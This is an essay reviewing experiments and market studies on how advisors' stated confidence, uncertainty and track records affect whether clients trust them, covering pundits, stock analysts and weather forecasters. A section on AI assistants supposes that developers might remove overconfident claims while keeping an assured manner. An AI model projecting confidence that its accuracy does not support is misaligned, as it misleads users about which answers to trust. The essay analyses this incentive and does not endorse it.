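A candid advisor still has to attract clients before any errors come to light. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman claims that people and organizations do not want an unbiased appreciation of uncertainty. Gaertig and Simmons think that researchers had failed to distinguish hesitant advisors from uncertain advice, either of which a listener can dislike. A hesitant advisor expresses doubt about their own judgement, as in "I am not sure, but I think the Cubs will win". Uncertain advice describes the outcome as open, as in "there is a 57% chance that the Cubs will win", and an advisor can give it without hesitation.

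In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) varied the advisor's confidence and the uncertainty of the advice separately in 11 studies with 4,806 participants. In most of the studies, participants predicted the results of that day's basketball or baseball games and earned a bonus for correct predictions. The advice was always good because the researchers took it from betting markets. Participants rated how persuasive the advice was and how knowledgeable and trustworthy the advisor seemed, among other qualities, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020).

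Advisors who began with "I am not sure" got worse ratings. Those who gave uncertain advice generally did not. *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), a blog post that quotes the results at length, gives the details for each wording:

| Wording of the advice | Rating compared with a flat prediction |
|---|---|
| A range of points | No worse |
| "There is a 57% chance that…" | Better |
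| "There is about a 57% chance that…" | Better |
| "I am X% confident that…" | The same |
| "…will probably win" | Worse |

Participants were also no less likely to follow uncertain advice when they made their own predictions. *Advisers and Uncertain Advice* (2018) mentions similar results for finance and weather, which make it less likely that the finding is peculiar to sports fans.

The effect of the wording is hard to explain by content alone. Saying that a team would "probably" win hurt the advisor, but saying that it was "more likely" to win did not, though the two phrases mean nearly the same thing. Perhaps "probably" sounds like backing away from a claim, while "more likely" sounds like a comparison that someone has worked out. Participants also preferred a figure of 57% to a flat prediction, even though 57% conveys more doubt than "probably" usually does. An exact number may suggest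 that the advisor has done some analysis, and so signal competence as well as doubt.

In the last two studies, participants had to choose between advisors. When one made flat predictions and the other gave approximate chances, more than four in five chose the one who gave chances, whether that advisor came first or second. Price and Stone's experiment found a weaker preference in the opposite direction, with two thirds choosing the overconfident advisor. Gaertig and Simmons concluded that advisors have no realistic incentive to be overconfident.

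This conclusion may be too broad. Sports fans know that nobody can be certain who will win, so an advisor who says flatly that the Cubs will win is either simplifying or foolish. Doubt about a coming game also reflects little on the advisor. But when a client asks a pharmacist for the safe dose of a drug, the answer is already known, and replying with "57%" would suggest that the pharmacist hadn't learned it. The wording "I am X% confident" comes closest to this kind of personal doubt. Advisors who used it were rated no worse than those who made flat predictions, but they didn't get the better ratings that advisors got for saying "a 57% chance."

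Some buyers also have to pass advice on to others. *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* reports, from its author's experience preparing population projections for local councils, that planners usually want a single figure for each year. They know the future is uncertain, but a single number is easier to explain to elected politicians. A buyer in that position may choose the less candid advisor without being misled.

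### Ranges around a best guess

In the 2018 studies, participants mostly said what they thought of an advisor. In *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) focused on whether people would replace their own estimate with the advisor's. In 12 studies with 17,615 participants, everyone first made a prediction, usually about a game, and then saw an advisor's best guess. In most of the studies, they then chose which of the two to submit for a bonus. Some participants saw only the best guess, for example that two football teams would score 45 points in total. The others also saw a confidence interval, a range that should contain the result a stated share of the time, such as a 75% chance that the total would be between 30 and 60 points.

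The interval made the advice slightly more popular in 11 of the 12 studies, the opposite of what we would expect if people disliked uncertainty. In the ten studies on sports, participants chose the advice about 3 percentage points more often when it had an interval, and the difference was statistically significant in five of them. An effect of that size would add far fewer followers than the 17 clients in a hundred that Price and Stone's overconfident advisor gained. The finding is better evidence that advisors aren't penalized for stating doubt than that candid advisors will prosper.

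Gaertig and Simmons offer two explanations for the gain. People who know the world is uncertain may find a single number hard to believe. An interval also helps people check their own guess, because someone who predicted 70 points and sees a range of 30 to 60 has reason to reconsider. One of the studies suggests that the effect extends beyond future events. Participants guessed how many of 100 people in an earlier survey had preferred politics to sports, a question with a fixed answer, and they also tended to prefer advice with an interval.

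The researchers also showed some participants how the advisor had done on earlier games, with or without intervals, because they wondered whether intervals would lose their appeal once people saw results fall outside them. This information did not change the effect. The quality of the advice made no difference either, in a study that gave half the participants good predictions of how many hits two baseball teams would make and the other half predictions that the researchers had spoiled by adding or subtracting between five and eight hits at random. People therefore accepted stated uncertainty whether or not the advisor's accuracy justified the range, so a careless advisor could gain the same few points by attaching a range to any guess.

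Some buyers go further and hold high confidence against an advisor. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, reflective people preferred moderately confident advisors and tended to take high confidence as a sign of incompetence. People who scored poorly on the study's test of reflection, a set of short problems whose first, tempting answer is wrong, took high confidence as a sign of expertise. The same forecast can therefore attract one client and put off another, and an average over all buyers would hide both reactions. An advisor with mostly reflective clients would have a reason to state moderate confidence even if no one ever checked the results.

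### How far the two views conflict

The experiments on each side differ in what "confident" meant and in what participants knew about the advisor's accuracy.

| Study | How advisors showed confidence | What participants learned about accuracy | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price and Stone | Stated probabilities | Results for 24 stocks, hard to keep count of | The overconfident advisor |
| Radzevick and Moore | Stated confidence | Results of earlier rounds | The more confident advisor |
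| Kennedy, Anderson and Moore | Mostly manner | Clear performance information | Overconfident people kept their status |
| Tenney and MacCoun's team (2007) | Words | One obvious mistake | The uncertain witness |
| Sah and colleagues, first study | Stated percentages | The true answer, five times | The accurate advisor |
| Tenney and colleagues (2019) | Words or manner | One poor score | The cautious candidate after words, the confident one after manner |
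| Gaertig and Simmons (2018) | Flat predictions, chances or ranges | Usually nothing, as games were still to come | The advisor who gave chances |

Differences between the studies explain much of the apparent conflict. People turned against confident speakers when the speaker had made an explicit claim and the mistake was impossible to miss. Sah and colleagues suspected that Price and Stone got a different result because participants in that earlier study had to work harder to judge the advisors' calibration. Radzevick and Moore's results are the hardest to reconcile with the calibration hypothesis, since their guessers could learn from earlier rounds and still paid for confidence. But those advisors made ordinary mistakes, spread over several competing sellers, and nobody saw the same advisor fail five times in a row.

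The 2019 experiment gives a rough idea of how many buyers must see an advisor's errors before overconfidence no longer wins a majority. The candidate who boasted in words had the support of 68% of people who did not know the scores and 40% of people who did. If buyers in a market divide the same way, that candidate keeps a majority until about 64% of them have seen the scores. A candidate who was confident only in manner would keep a majority even if everyone had seen them. These figures come from one choice between two poor performers, so they are more useful as an illustration than as a measurement. They still suggest that a few well-informed buyers would not be enough to protect candid advisors.

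Gaertig and Simmons's findings conflict with the rival view less than their conclusion implies. Their overconfident advisor made flat predictions, while Price and Stone's gave probabilities that were more extreme than the facts justified. An advisor whose honest estimate is 57% can say "57%", "90%" or "certain". The 2018 studies show that buyers may prefer either number to certainty, but not that they prefer 57% to 90%. In one laboratory study, the preference for uncertain over flat advice was greater when the stated probability was larger. An advisor could therefore replace false certainty with an inflated probability and seem both candid and well informed. Only feedback would expose the inflated number, so the argument again depends on whether buyers can see errors.

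### Consequences for AI assistants

If this view is right, users will initially favour an assistant that sounds sure, then leave it when they catch it making confident mistakes. Of two assistants that are right equally often, the one that says when it might be wrong should keep more of its users. The prediction is strongest for tasks where mistakes show quickly, such as computer code that fails to run or a wrong train time. It is much weaker for an answer about a legal contract that may never end up in court, because the user may never find out about a mistake, whereas participants in the witness experiments did.

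The view also implies that an assistant can be both candid and popular if it expresses doubt in the right form. An assistant that starts by apologising for possibly being wrong resembles the advisor who said "I am not sure". One that says a repair will cost between $300 and $450 in nine cases out of ten gives uncertain advice without sounding hesitant, and should lose few users as a result. Statistical models supplied the advice in ten of the 12 confidence-interval studies, so there is some evidence that people accept a stated range from a machine. However, those models only produced forecasts, and could not seem hesitant or assured in conversation.

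An assistant that abstains gives the user neither an estimate nor a range to act on, and "I don't know" is closer to hesitation than to a 57% chance. Gaertig and Simmons's results therefore give a developer little reason to expect users to accept frequent abstention. Any hope would have to come from the research on errors, in which people who had admitted doubt suffered less when something went wrong. But an abstaining assistant would benefit only if users discovered that a rival's answers to the same questions were false, and most people who get an answer elsewhere will not go back to compare.

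An overconfident claim such as "this will certainly work" should be riskier for an assistant in a written conversation than for a person in a meeting, because users can reread it and show it to others. Confidence conveyed by fluent prose or a brisk tone is still as easy to deny as confidence conveyed by a firm voice, and spoken assistants have a voice as well. Developers who learn that users punish explicit claims might therefore remove the claims and keep the assured manner. Users would then have fewer false statements to complain about but would be no better able to tell which answers to trust.

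## When a buyer can tell that an advisor is overconfident

The two views differ on what happens after a confident advisor makes mistakes. In most of the experiments where people turned against an overconfident advisor, the researchers pointed out the mistakes. Outside the laboratory, a client may have to wait or pay to find out whether the advisor was right, and may never find out.

### Paying to check an advisor

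In their second study, Sah and colleagues varied how easily people could find out whether their advisor was right. The 377 participants did the same weight-guessing task with five photographs, and again had an advisor who was confident or unconfident and always right or always wrong. About a third learned after each photograph whether the advisor had been right, and another third never learned. The rest could buy this information for any photograph with a lottery ticket, half the most they could earn from a single estimate.

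The table gives the weight of advice in each group, averaged over accurate and inaccurate advisors.

| Accuracy feedback | Confident advisor | Unconfident advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| One lottery ticket each time | 0.77 | 0.54 |

When participants got free feedback, they followed accurate advisors much further than inaccurate ones, and the advisor's confidence made no statistically reliable difference. Without feedback, accuracy had no effect, and participants moved almost all the way towards the advice of confident advisors, including those who were wrong every time.

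Participants without feedback gave confident, accurate advisors an average credibility rating of 3.54, compared with 4.41 from participants who had seen that the advice was right. Yet the two groups followed those advisors to about the same extent (0.89 and 0.84). Sah and colleagues suggest that participants may have followed an advisor they could not verify because they had nothing else to go on. A client in that position may honestly report doubts about an advisor and still follow the advice.

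When feedback cost a ticket, 44% of participants bought it at least once: 35% of those with a confident advisor and 53% of those with an unconfident one. Out of five opportunities, participants with a confident advisor bought feedback 0.63 times on average, compared with 1.58 times for those with an unconfident advisor. The advisor's accuracy made no difference to how often participants bought feedback.

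| | Weight given to a confident advisor | Weight given to an unconfident advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Never bought feedback | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| Bought feedback at least once | 0.67 | 0.68 |

Confidence persuaded only the participants who never bought feedback. Feedback may not explain this difference, because participants chose whether to buy it, as Sah and colleagues caution. The buyers may have been more suspicious people who would have ignored the advisor's confidence anyway. The comparison between free feedback and no feedback is more reliable, because the researchers assigned participants to those groups at random. Confident advisors had an advantage of 0.33 without feedback and 0.09 with free feedback.

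### Why confident advice goes unchecked

Suppose a client takes an advisor's stated confidence at face value when deciding whether to pay for a check. If the advisor claims 95%, the client expects a mistake one time in 20, so the check looks like a waste of money. If the advisor claims 30%, the client expects a mistake seven times in ten. This reasoning works only if the stated figures are accurate, and the client needs the check because they may not be. When an advisor who is right 70% of the time claims 95%, clients expect 5 mistakes in 100 instead of the actual 30, so they are less likely to pay for checks that could expose the overconfidence.

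A sensible participant might have bought feedback only once or twice, since a ticket spent on the first photograph could improve four later estimates, while one spent on the fifth could improve none. Checking confident advisors least is harder to defend, because participants relied on those advisors most and so had the most to lose if the advice was bad. Similarly, a patient told "it's your gallbladder" may book the operation without seeking the second opinion they might have sought if told "it might be your gallbladder."

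A client might still catch an overconfident advisor by noticing that the advisor claims to be certain when the evidence is mixed. Woo (2025) examined this mismatch in *The Role of Adviser Confidence during Advice-Taking*. When an advisor was highly confident although the available information varied, participants tended to become surer of their own answer if the advisor agreed with it and less sure if the advisor disagreed. A client who had spotted the overconfidence would have reason to discount the advice in both cases. Woo concludes that people use an advisor's confidence to interpret the information and to judge their own performance, which is nearly the reverse of using the information to judge the advisor.

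### Agreement as a stand-in for accuracy

Clients who never learn the right answer can still compare the advice with their own opinion. On yes-or-no questions, client and advisor agree when both are right or both are wrong. If the client is right a share *a* of the time, the advisor is right a share *b* of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the rate of agreement is *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). If the client does better than chance, that rate rises with the advisor's accuracy, but more slowly than the accuracy does.

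| How often the client is right | Agreement with an advisor who is right 80% of the time | Agreement with an advisor who is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 74% | 58% |
| 70% | 62% | 54% |
| 55% | 53% | 51% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

Agreement lets a knowledgeable client tell these advisors apart fairly well, but it doesn't help clients who are guessing, who most need advice.

Clients can improve on a simple count by giving more weight to the questions they feel sure about. Someone who knows Lisbon well but not Lima learns more about an advisor from a disagreement about Lisbon than from one about Lima. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020) proposed in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* that people judge advisors this way when they have no feedback. In their first experiment, 46 participants repeatedly judged which of two boxes contained more dots and heard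 from four computer-generated advisors. Two advisors were right 80% of the time and two were right 60% of the time. In each pair, one advisor was always right when it claimed to be sure, while the other's confidence was unrelated to its accuracy.

Even participants who had no feedback on individual answers were more influenced by accurate advisors and by advisors whose confidence tracked their accuracy. So people can sometimes recognize unwarranted confidence without being told who was right. But these participants had favourable conditions. Each received a hundred pieces of advice from each advisor, all on the same simple task, and the advisors' mistakes were unrelated to the participant's own.

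In a second experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung removed the link between agreement and accuracy. Some advisors often agreed with the participant but were right only 60% of the time, because they tended to make the same mistakes as the participant. Others were right 80% of the time but agreed less. Participants without feedback rated the agreeing advisors as more competent, and accuracy had no reliable effect on their ratings, though it did slightly affect how much the advisors influenced them. With feedback, accuracy had the largest effect on ratings, but participants still favoured advisors who agreed with them.

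The third experiment kept overall accuracy and agreement the same across advisors but varied when each advisor agreed with the participant. Participants with feedback gave their highest ratings to the advisor who tended to agree when they were unsure, and their lowest to the one who tended to agree when they were confident. Participants without feedback rated the advisor who tended to agree when they were confident highest, but not reliably higher than the one who tended to agree when they were unsure. An advisor who shares a client's assumptions may therefore earn trust on questions where both are confident and wrong. If a financial advisor and an investor have read the same optimistic articles about property, their agreement is weak evidence that prices will rise.

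These results concern ratings and influence. Jaquiery's *Psychology of advisor choice* reports whom participants chose to consult after trying both advisors.

| Choice between two advisors | Task | Chosen without feedback | Chosen after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate rather than less accurate | Counting dots | More accurate, 57% | Not tested |
| More accurate rather than less accurate | Dating events | More accurate, 45% | More accurate, 67% |
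| More agreeing rather than less agreeing | Counting dots | More agreeing, 61% | Not tested |
| More agreeing rather than less agreeing | Dating events | More agreeing, 63% | More agreeing, 52% |
| More accurate rather than more agreeing | Counting dots | More accurate, 54% | Not tested |
| More accurate rather than more agreeing | Dating events | More accurate, 49% | More accurate, 81% |

Without feedback, participants preferred the advisor who agreed with them more often when both advisors were similarly accurate. When that advisor was less accurate, participants had no preference on average, because some strongly favoured the advisor who agreed more and others strongly favoured the more accurate one. The appeal of agreement therefore has limits, but half of the participants still chose the worse advisor, so buyers' choices give a market poor protection against bad advice.

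After feedback, participants chose the more accurate advisor over the more agreeing one 81% of the time. Jaquiery analysed the choices of only 33 people, and each advisor stayed in the same place on the screen, which could have affected the choice. Position alone cannot explain the gap between 81% and 49%, since the advisors' positions were fixed for both groups. Participants could apparently use information about accuracy once they had it, as those with free feedback did in the study by Sah and colleagues.

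People may also use agreement as a substitute for performance information when they judge machines. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) found that people's agreement with a model affected how much they relied on it when they had no information about its performance. This effect changed once they saw overall performance figures.

### How long a track record has to be

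A few results may not be enough to show that an advisor is overconfident. An honest advisor who claims 90% confidence will still be wrong one time in ten, so a client has to decide how many mistakes are too many. Suppose the client collects 20 forecasts made at 90% and dismisses the advisor if five or more prove wrong. The client would wrongly dismiss about 4% of honest advisors, and would dismiss about 76% of overconfident advisors whose forecasts are right only 70% of the time.

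Researchers commonly plan a test so that it has a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which they call 80% power. By the usual approximation, a client who applied those standards to an advisor who is right 70% of the time would need the following number of resolved forecasts, meaning forecasts whose outcome is known:

| Confidence the advisor claims | Resolved forecasts needed |
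|---|---|
| 90% | About 20 |
| 85% | About 42 |
| 80% | About 110 |
| 75% | About 480 |

These figures assume a one-sided test, in which the client looks only for too many mistakes. Reducing the exaggeration from 20 points to 10 makes it more than five times as hard to detect. An advisor who exaggerates moderately may therefore keep most of the benefit with little risk of being caught. Sah and colleagues raise a similar possibility about Price and Stone's experiment, where the overconfident advisor's figures were only 15 points more extreme than the moderate one's.

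A client may have good evidence that an advisor exaggerates long before knowing whether a rival is more skilful. To tell an advisor who is right 70% of the time from one who is right 65% of the time, by the same standards, a client needs about 1,080 resolved forecasts from each. At one forecast a quarter from each, this would take 270 years, compared with five years to expose the advisor who claims 90% and is right 70% of the time. Serious overconfidence is easier to detect because the gap is larger and because the client can compare the advisor's record with the advisor's own claim.

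Clients who judge advisors by how often they agree with them need even more advice to tell good advisors from bad ones. When results are known, telling an advisor who is right 80% of the time from one who is right 60% of the time takes about 64 pieces of advice from each. A client who is right 70% of the time would agree with the first advisor 62% of the time and the second 54% of the time, and would need about 470 pieces of advice from each to tell them apart by agreement alone.

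All these calculations assume that forecasts are independent. If an advisor forecasts that house prices will rise on 20 streets, those forecasts depend mostly on the same housing market, and all 20 could fail together even if the advisor is well calibrated. Many statements also never prove clearly right or wrong. Sah and colleagues contrast weather forecasters, whose calibration people can readily assess, with political candidates and management consultants, whose predictions are often vague, hedged with conditions or too distant to check. A consultant could spend a whole career saying that mergers "will create real value over the long term" without giving buyers a prediction they could use to judge the consultant's accuracy.

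A client with enough results can also score them badly. In Price and Stone's experiment, according to Sah and colleagues, both advisors made the same calls and were right about 18 of the 24 stocks. Suppose the moderate advisor claimed 75% every time and the overconfident one 90%. The 90% claim was closer to the outcome whenever the call was right, so a student comparing the advisors stock by stock would favour the overconfident one 18 to 6. On the Brier score, where lower is better, the moderate advisor does better, with 0.1875 against 0.21, because the score penalizes large misses more heavily. Students could have paid attention to every result and still preferred the overconfident advisor.

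The students could have detected the overconfidence by checking how often the advisor's 90% claims failed. If those claims were accurate, the chance of missing six or more of 24 calls would be only about 3%. But people who are watching two advisors compete have little reason to make that check.

### When overstating pays

A simple rule shows how these obstacles affect an advisor's incentives. It is an illustration, and no experiment has measured all its parts together. Overstating confidence pays when

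*g* > *v* × *e* × *L*

Here *g* is the business the advisor gains from each overconfident piece of advice, *e* is the share of advice that proves wrong, and *v* is the share of those errors that clients see. *L* is the business the advisor loses for each error clients see, beyond what a candid advisor would lose for the same mistake.

Suppose an advisor gains $5 of business each time they overstate their confidence, loses $50 of future business for each error clients notice, and is wrong 30% of the time. If clients noticed every error, overstating would lose an average of 0.3 × $50 = $15 each time, more than the $5 it brings in. Overstating is profitable only if clients notice fewer than one third of the errors.

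If a better advisor were wrong only 10% of the time and the other figures stayed the same, overstating would cost at most $5, so the advisor would break even only if clients saw every error. Exposure does less to restrain skilled advisors because they have fewer errors to expose. That may help explain why competition still produced overconfidence when Radzevick and Moore let the quality of their advisors vary. Making advice more accurate could also weaken the incentive to be candid about the mistakes that remain, unless the penalty for each one rises.

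The share of errors that clients see also depends on the advisor's confidence. In the study by Sah and colleagues, participants who had to pay for feedback bought it for about 13% of the advice from confident advisors and 32% from unconfident ones. If clients in the example checked at those rates and had no other way to learn of errors, overstating would cost the advisor who is wrong 30% of the time an expected $1.90 or so at the lower rate and about $4.70 at the higher one. Someone who watched how often clients check candid advisors would therefore overestimate the risk of being caught overstating.

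A larger penalty could make up for clients discovering fewer errors. If a client who discovers an overconfident error warns others, the error might cost the advisor $500 instead of $50. The share of errors that clients must discover for overconfidence to only break even would then fall from one third to one thirtieth for the advisor who is wrong 30% of the time, and from all errors to one tenth for the better advisor. A market could then restrain overconfidence even if most clients never checked the advice, as long as the few who did could tell others what they found.

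## Track records of pundits, analysts and forecasters in real markets

Pundits, stock analysts and weather forecasters publish predictions for years, so their audiences could check far more results than the handful that buyers see in laboratory experiments. If track records can correct overconfidence, they have had time to do so in these markets. Some of these markets reward accuracy, but several reward optimism or entertainment at least as much.

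Researchers who study real markets seldom have a measure of how confident advisers are. A stock analyst who forecasts earnings of $2.10 a share when colleagues forecast $2.00 is optimistic, and one who forecasts $4.00 is bold, but neither has said how sure they are. Evidence about accuracy, optimism and boldness can show whether buyers care about track records, but only evidence about stated certainty bears directly on the confidence heuristic.

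### Pundits and their audiences

Smith and Wooten (2013), in *Pundits*, studied sport because a baseball game has a winner within hours, while someone who recommends a share can always say the prediction needs more time. Starting a week before the 2012 baseball playoffs, they collected more than a billion tweets that mentioned the teams or their cities, and used search patterns to pick out 1.6 million predictions. They measured confidence by the strength of the verb, so predicting that one team would "destroy" another counted as confident, but predicting that it would "beat" the other did not. They measured reward by the number of followers, after adjusting for the age of the account, how often it tweeted and other visible differences.

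| | Professional pundits | Amateur pundits |
|---|---|---|
| Extra followers for being right every time | 3.5% | 7% |
| Extra followers for being confident every time | Almost 17% | Almost 20% |

Nobody is right every time, so smaller changes are more realistic. Suppose a professional has 10,000 followers and the effects are proportional to the size of the change. Raising accuracy from 50% to 60% would add about 35 followers, while using strong verbs in ten more of every hundred predictions would add about 170.

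The amateurs gained from confidence as well as the professionals. No television network or newspaper had chosen the amateurs, so a preference among producers for confident guests does not explain their gains. Smith and Wooten conclude that the demand for confidence comes from the public.

The method probably understates the value of accuracy. The accounts listed as examples made between 9 and 39 predictions each. The sports network ESPN was right in 41% of 27 predictions, which coin tosses could easily produce. When a measure contains that much luck, its link with anything else looks weaker than it is. Most accounts were also years old, so people had followed them long before these games. And a tweet that the Bears will destroy their opponents predicts a big win as well as a likely one, and may be more fun to read. The research shows that popular pundits use stronger language, but not that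 followers took the language as a sign of knowledge.

*Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the best-known study of political experts, measured confidence more directly. Over about two decades, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. They gave probabilities for outcomes such as whether a country's economy would grow faster, so Tetlock could compare their stated certainty with what happened. On average they barely beat chance and did worse than simple statistical rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. The experts most sought by the media were more overconfident than their lesser-known colleagues. Tetlock had promised anonymity, so they had no audience to impress and may have believed their figures. The comparison doesn't show whether producers pick overconfident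 people or whether years of being asked for opinions make people overconfident.

### Investment influencers

Anyone who posts opinions about shares on a public platform leaves a record that followers could check. In *Finfluencers*, Kakhbod, Kazempour and colleagues (2024) examined 72 million messages by more than 29,000 users of StockTwits, a social network for discussing shares. They treated positive messages as advice to buy and negative ones as advice to sell, then compared the share's performance over the next 20 trading days with what common risk factors would predict. They used a statistical model to estimate how much of each user's result was skill and how much luck.

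By this estimate, 28% of users gave useful advice, 17% had no skill, and 55% were "antiskilled", meaning that followers would have done better to do the opposite of what they advised. Following the antiskilled users' advice led to abnormal returns of −2.3% a month, while following the skilled users' advice led to gains of up to 2.6%. Yet users who were more likely to be skilled had fewer followers. The researchers counted followers in February 2018, after the period over which they measured skill, so followers had had time to react to the results.

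Skilled users posted less and were less often positive about shares. They tended to go against recent price movements, while antiskilled users tended to recommend shares that had just risen. Kakhbod and colleagues conclude that people could use these habits to find skilled users but mostly don't. The Swiss Finance Institute's *Finfluencers under the Microscope* gives frequent, entertaining engagement as the most likely reason for popularity.

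Followers may deserve more sympathy, because these clues are weak. Someone who posts ten times as much as another user is only about 3 percentage points less likely to be skilled. Performance is also noisy. The median user's measured return was −0.37% a month, with a standard error of 2.86 points, so chance could easily have turned a typical loss into a gain. Followers who saw only a few months of advice would have struggled to judge skill, which the researchers needed millions of messages and a model to estimate. Many StockTwits users also had almost no audience, with a median of ten followers and a maximum of nearly 490,000.

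*Finfluencers* did not measure how confident users said they were. Posting often may make a user seem confident, but it also gives people more chances to notice that user. The result is evidence that a market can reward the wrong advisors, but it does not show that confidence was the reason.

### Fame from one bold forecast

Some advisors become known for a single success, such as predicting a market crash. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that an accurate prediction of an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. They derived this result from a model of forecasting, and found that data from two laboratory experiments and the Wall Street Journal's survey of economic forecasters were consistent with it.

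Suppose ten crashes occur in 200 quarters. A careful forecaster predicts four crashes, and three of them happen. That is one false alarm and seven missed crashes, or eight errors. A reckless forecaster predicts 50 crashes, and six happen. That is 44 false alarms and four missed crashes, or 48 errors. An investor who remembers only the correct predictions will hire the reckless forecaster, who made twice as many of them but six times as many errors.

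The Wall Street Journal data were three years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation. According to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, the forecasters who had big successes going against the majority were the worst over the long term. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* adds that people who overreact to signals are more likely to make such calls. Unlike buyers who see no results, buyers here see a spectacular, correct call, but it misleads them because nobody has published the rest of the forecaster's record beside it.

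Denrell and Fang observe that managers and entrepreneurs who make such predictions get promoted or appear on magazine covers, but their survey data cover accuracy, not careers. The survey also shows how bold the forecasts were but not how confident the forecasters were, since they gave only figures. An economist who predicts 9% inflation when everyone else predicts 3% may privately think that outcome is unlikely.

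Extreme forecasts are common even when they bring nobody fame. Halperin and Mazlish analysed the average forecasts in economic surveys covering 89 countries, some going back to 1989. Unusually high forecasts tended to be too high and unusually low ones too low, both one year ahead and several years ahead. Because these are averages, one reckless forecaster cannot explain the pattern, which persisted despite decades of published outcomes.

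### Stock analysts and their employers

Brokerage houses employ analysts to forecast company earnings, and they have both the means and a reason to track the accuracy of those forecasts. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, followed about 12,000 analysts at some 600 houses between 1983 and 2000. Because some companies are harder to forecast than others, they ranked analysts who covered the same company by the size of their errors. They then converted each rank into a score from 0 to 100 and averaged the scores over all the companies an analyst covered in three years.

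The researchers had no data on pay, so they used job moves to measure reward. They classed ten leading brokerage houses each year as high-status, because jobs there paid much better, and recorded which analysts moved up into this group or down out of it. The table adds the researchers' estimated effects to the average rates for analysts with at least three years' experience.

| Analysts | Moved down in a year | Moved up in a year |
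|---|---|---|
| Average | 7.8% | 2.7% |
| Least accurate tenth | 12.6% | 1.3% |
| Most accurate tenth | 5.3% | 3.9% |
| Most optimistic tenth, allowing for accuracy | 4.5% | 5.3% |

Inaccurate analysts were much more likely to lose a place at a leading brokerage house, and accurate ones were more likely to gain one. Highly accurate analysts also seemed less likely to move down, but that estimate was too imprecise to rely on. These results are good evidence that a working advice market can punish errors. Hong and Kubik note that employers may not have calculated accuracy scores. They may instead have judged how well analysts understood companies, an ability that earnings forecasts also reflect.

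However, optimism brought a larger reward than accuracy. The most optimistic tenth of analysts, whose forecasts were most often above the average of other analysts', were almost twice as likely as the average analyst to move up. Unusually pessimistic analysts suffered no clear penalty. Hong and Kubik argue that brokerages reward optimistic reports because they help sell shares, which brings in trading commissions and investment banking business. They cite press accounts that Merrill Lynch hired the optimistic internet analyst Henry Blodget after Jonathan Cohen, who relied on valuation models and would not go along with companies' own projections, had left.

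The penalty for poor accuracy also varied within the profession. The next table shows how much more likely analysts in the least accurate tenth were to move down in a given year.

| Circumstances | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1986–1995 | 8.1 |
| 1996–2000 | 4.6 |
| Analyst covers no shares that the employer helped to issue | About 6 |
| Such shares make up 5% of those the analyst covers | About 4 |
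| Analyst is not an "All-American" | 5.2 |
| Analyst is an "All-American" | 1.6 |

During the stock market boom of the late 1990s, promoting shares was especially profitable. Money managers vote for the best analysts in an annual magazine poll, and the winners are called "All-Americans". Forecasting skill is one of the main grounds for the award, but later errors harmed analysts much less once they had won it. A reputation earned through accurate forecasts can therefore protect an analyst whose later forecasts are wrong. Some of these differences are statistically weak, but they all fit the idea that employers punish errors less when an analyst brings in business in other ways.

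Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs for inaccurate forecasts. They were also more likely to lose them for bold forecasts, which departed from those of their colleagues, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. The market therefore discouraged newer analysts from making the striking predictions that can make a pundit famous, but it would also penalize those who had good reasons to disagree.

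Expert clients may prefer consistent errors to small ones. *Analyst forecast consistency* found that analysts with consistent errors were less likely to be demoted and more likely to win awards. Suppose one analyst's forecasts are always five cents too low, while another's are three cents too high or too low at random. The second is more accurate, but a client who knows the first analyst's habit can add five cents and get the exact figure. Consistency brought greater rewards, and accuracy smaller ones, where large institutional investors were present. To benefit from consistency, clients must know an advisor's record well enough to correct the advice.

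Regulation did not end the rewards for biased forecasts. The 2003 Global Settlement between US regulators and large investment banks addressed conflicts of interest in the banks' research. *Career concerns of banking analysts* examined analysts who forecast the earnings of banks that might later employ them. Their first forecast of the year for such a bank was relatively optimistic, and their last was relatively pessimistic, which gave the bank an easy target to beat. This pattern was stronger after the settlement, and the more biased analysts were more likely to move to a more reputable bank.

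### Financial advisers with misconduct on file

Egan, Matvos and Seru, in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), assembled the employment and disciplinary histories of all US financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, such as selling unsuitable investments or making unauthorised trades. Roughly half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those who did found another job in the industry within a year. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again.

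Clients could look up most of these offences in a free public register, but many evidently didn't. This is discouraging for anyone who relies on published records, because although misconduct is different from inaccuracy or overconfidence, a client's complaint is much easier to understand than a calibration score. The firms that hired offenders tended to pay less and to have more misconduct already, and misconduct was concentrated at firms serving ordinary households. A bad record did hurt advisers, but they could still find work in one part of the market because its customers were the least likely to check.

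### Rain forecasts and daily feedback

Weather forecasters state probabilities, and few advisors get quicker feedback. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compared about 169,000 of the US broadcaster's forecasts with recorded rainfall at 42 places over 14 months. The channel's short-range forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated. But when it gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, rain fell only 5.5% of the time.

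The broadcaster issued that forecast about 117 times at each place, or roughly twice a week. A resident who wrote down the results would have expected about 23 rainy days and seen about six. Anyone could have collected this evidence for free, yet the error was still there when Bickel and Kim checked. They suggest it arose because forecasters changed a description, for instance from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", instead of adjusting the probabilities directly, and a computer program then altered the figure to match.

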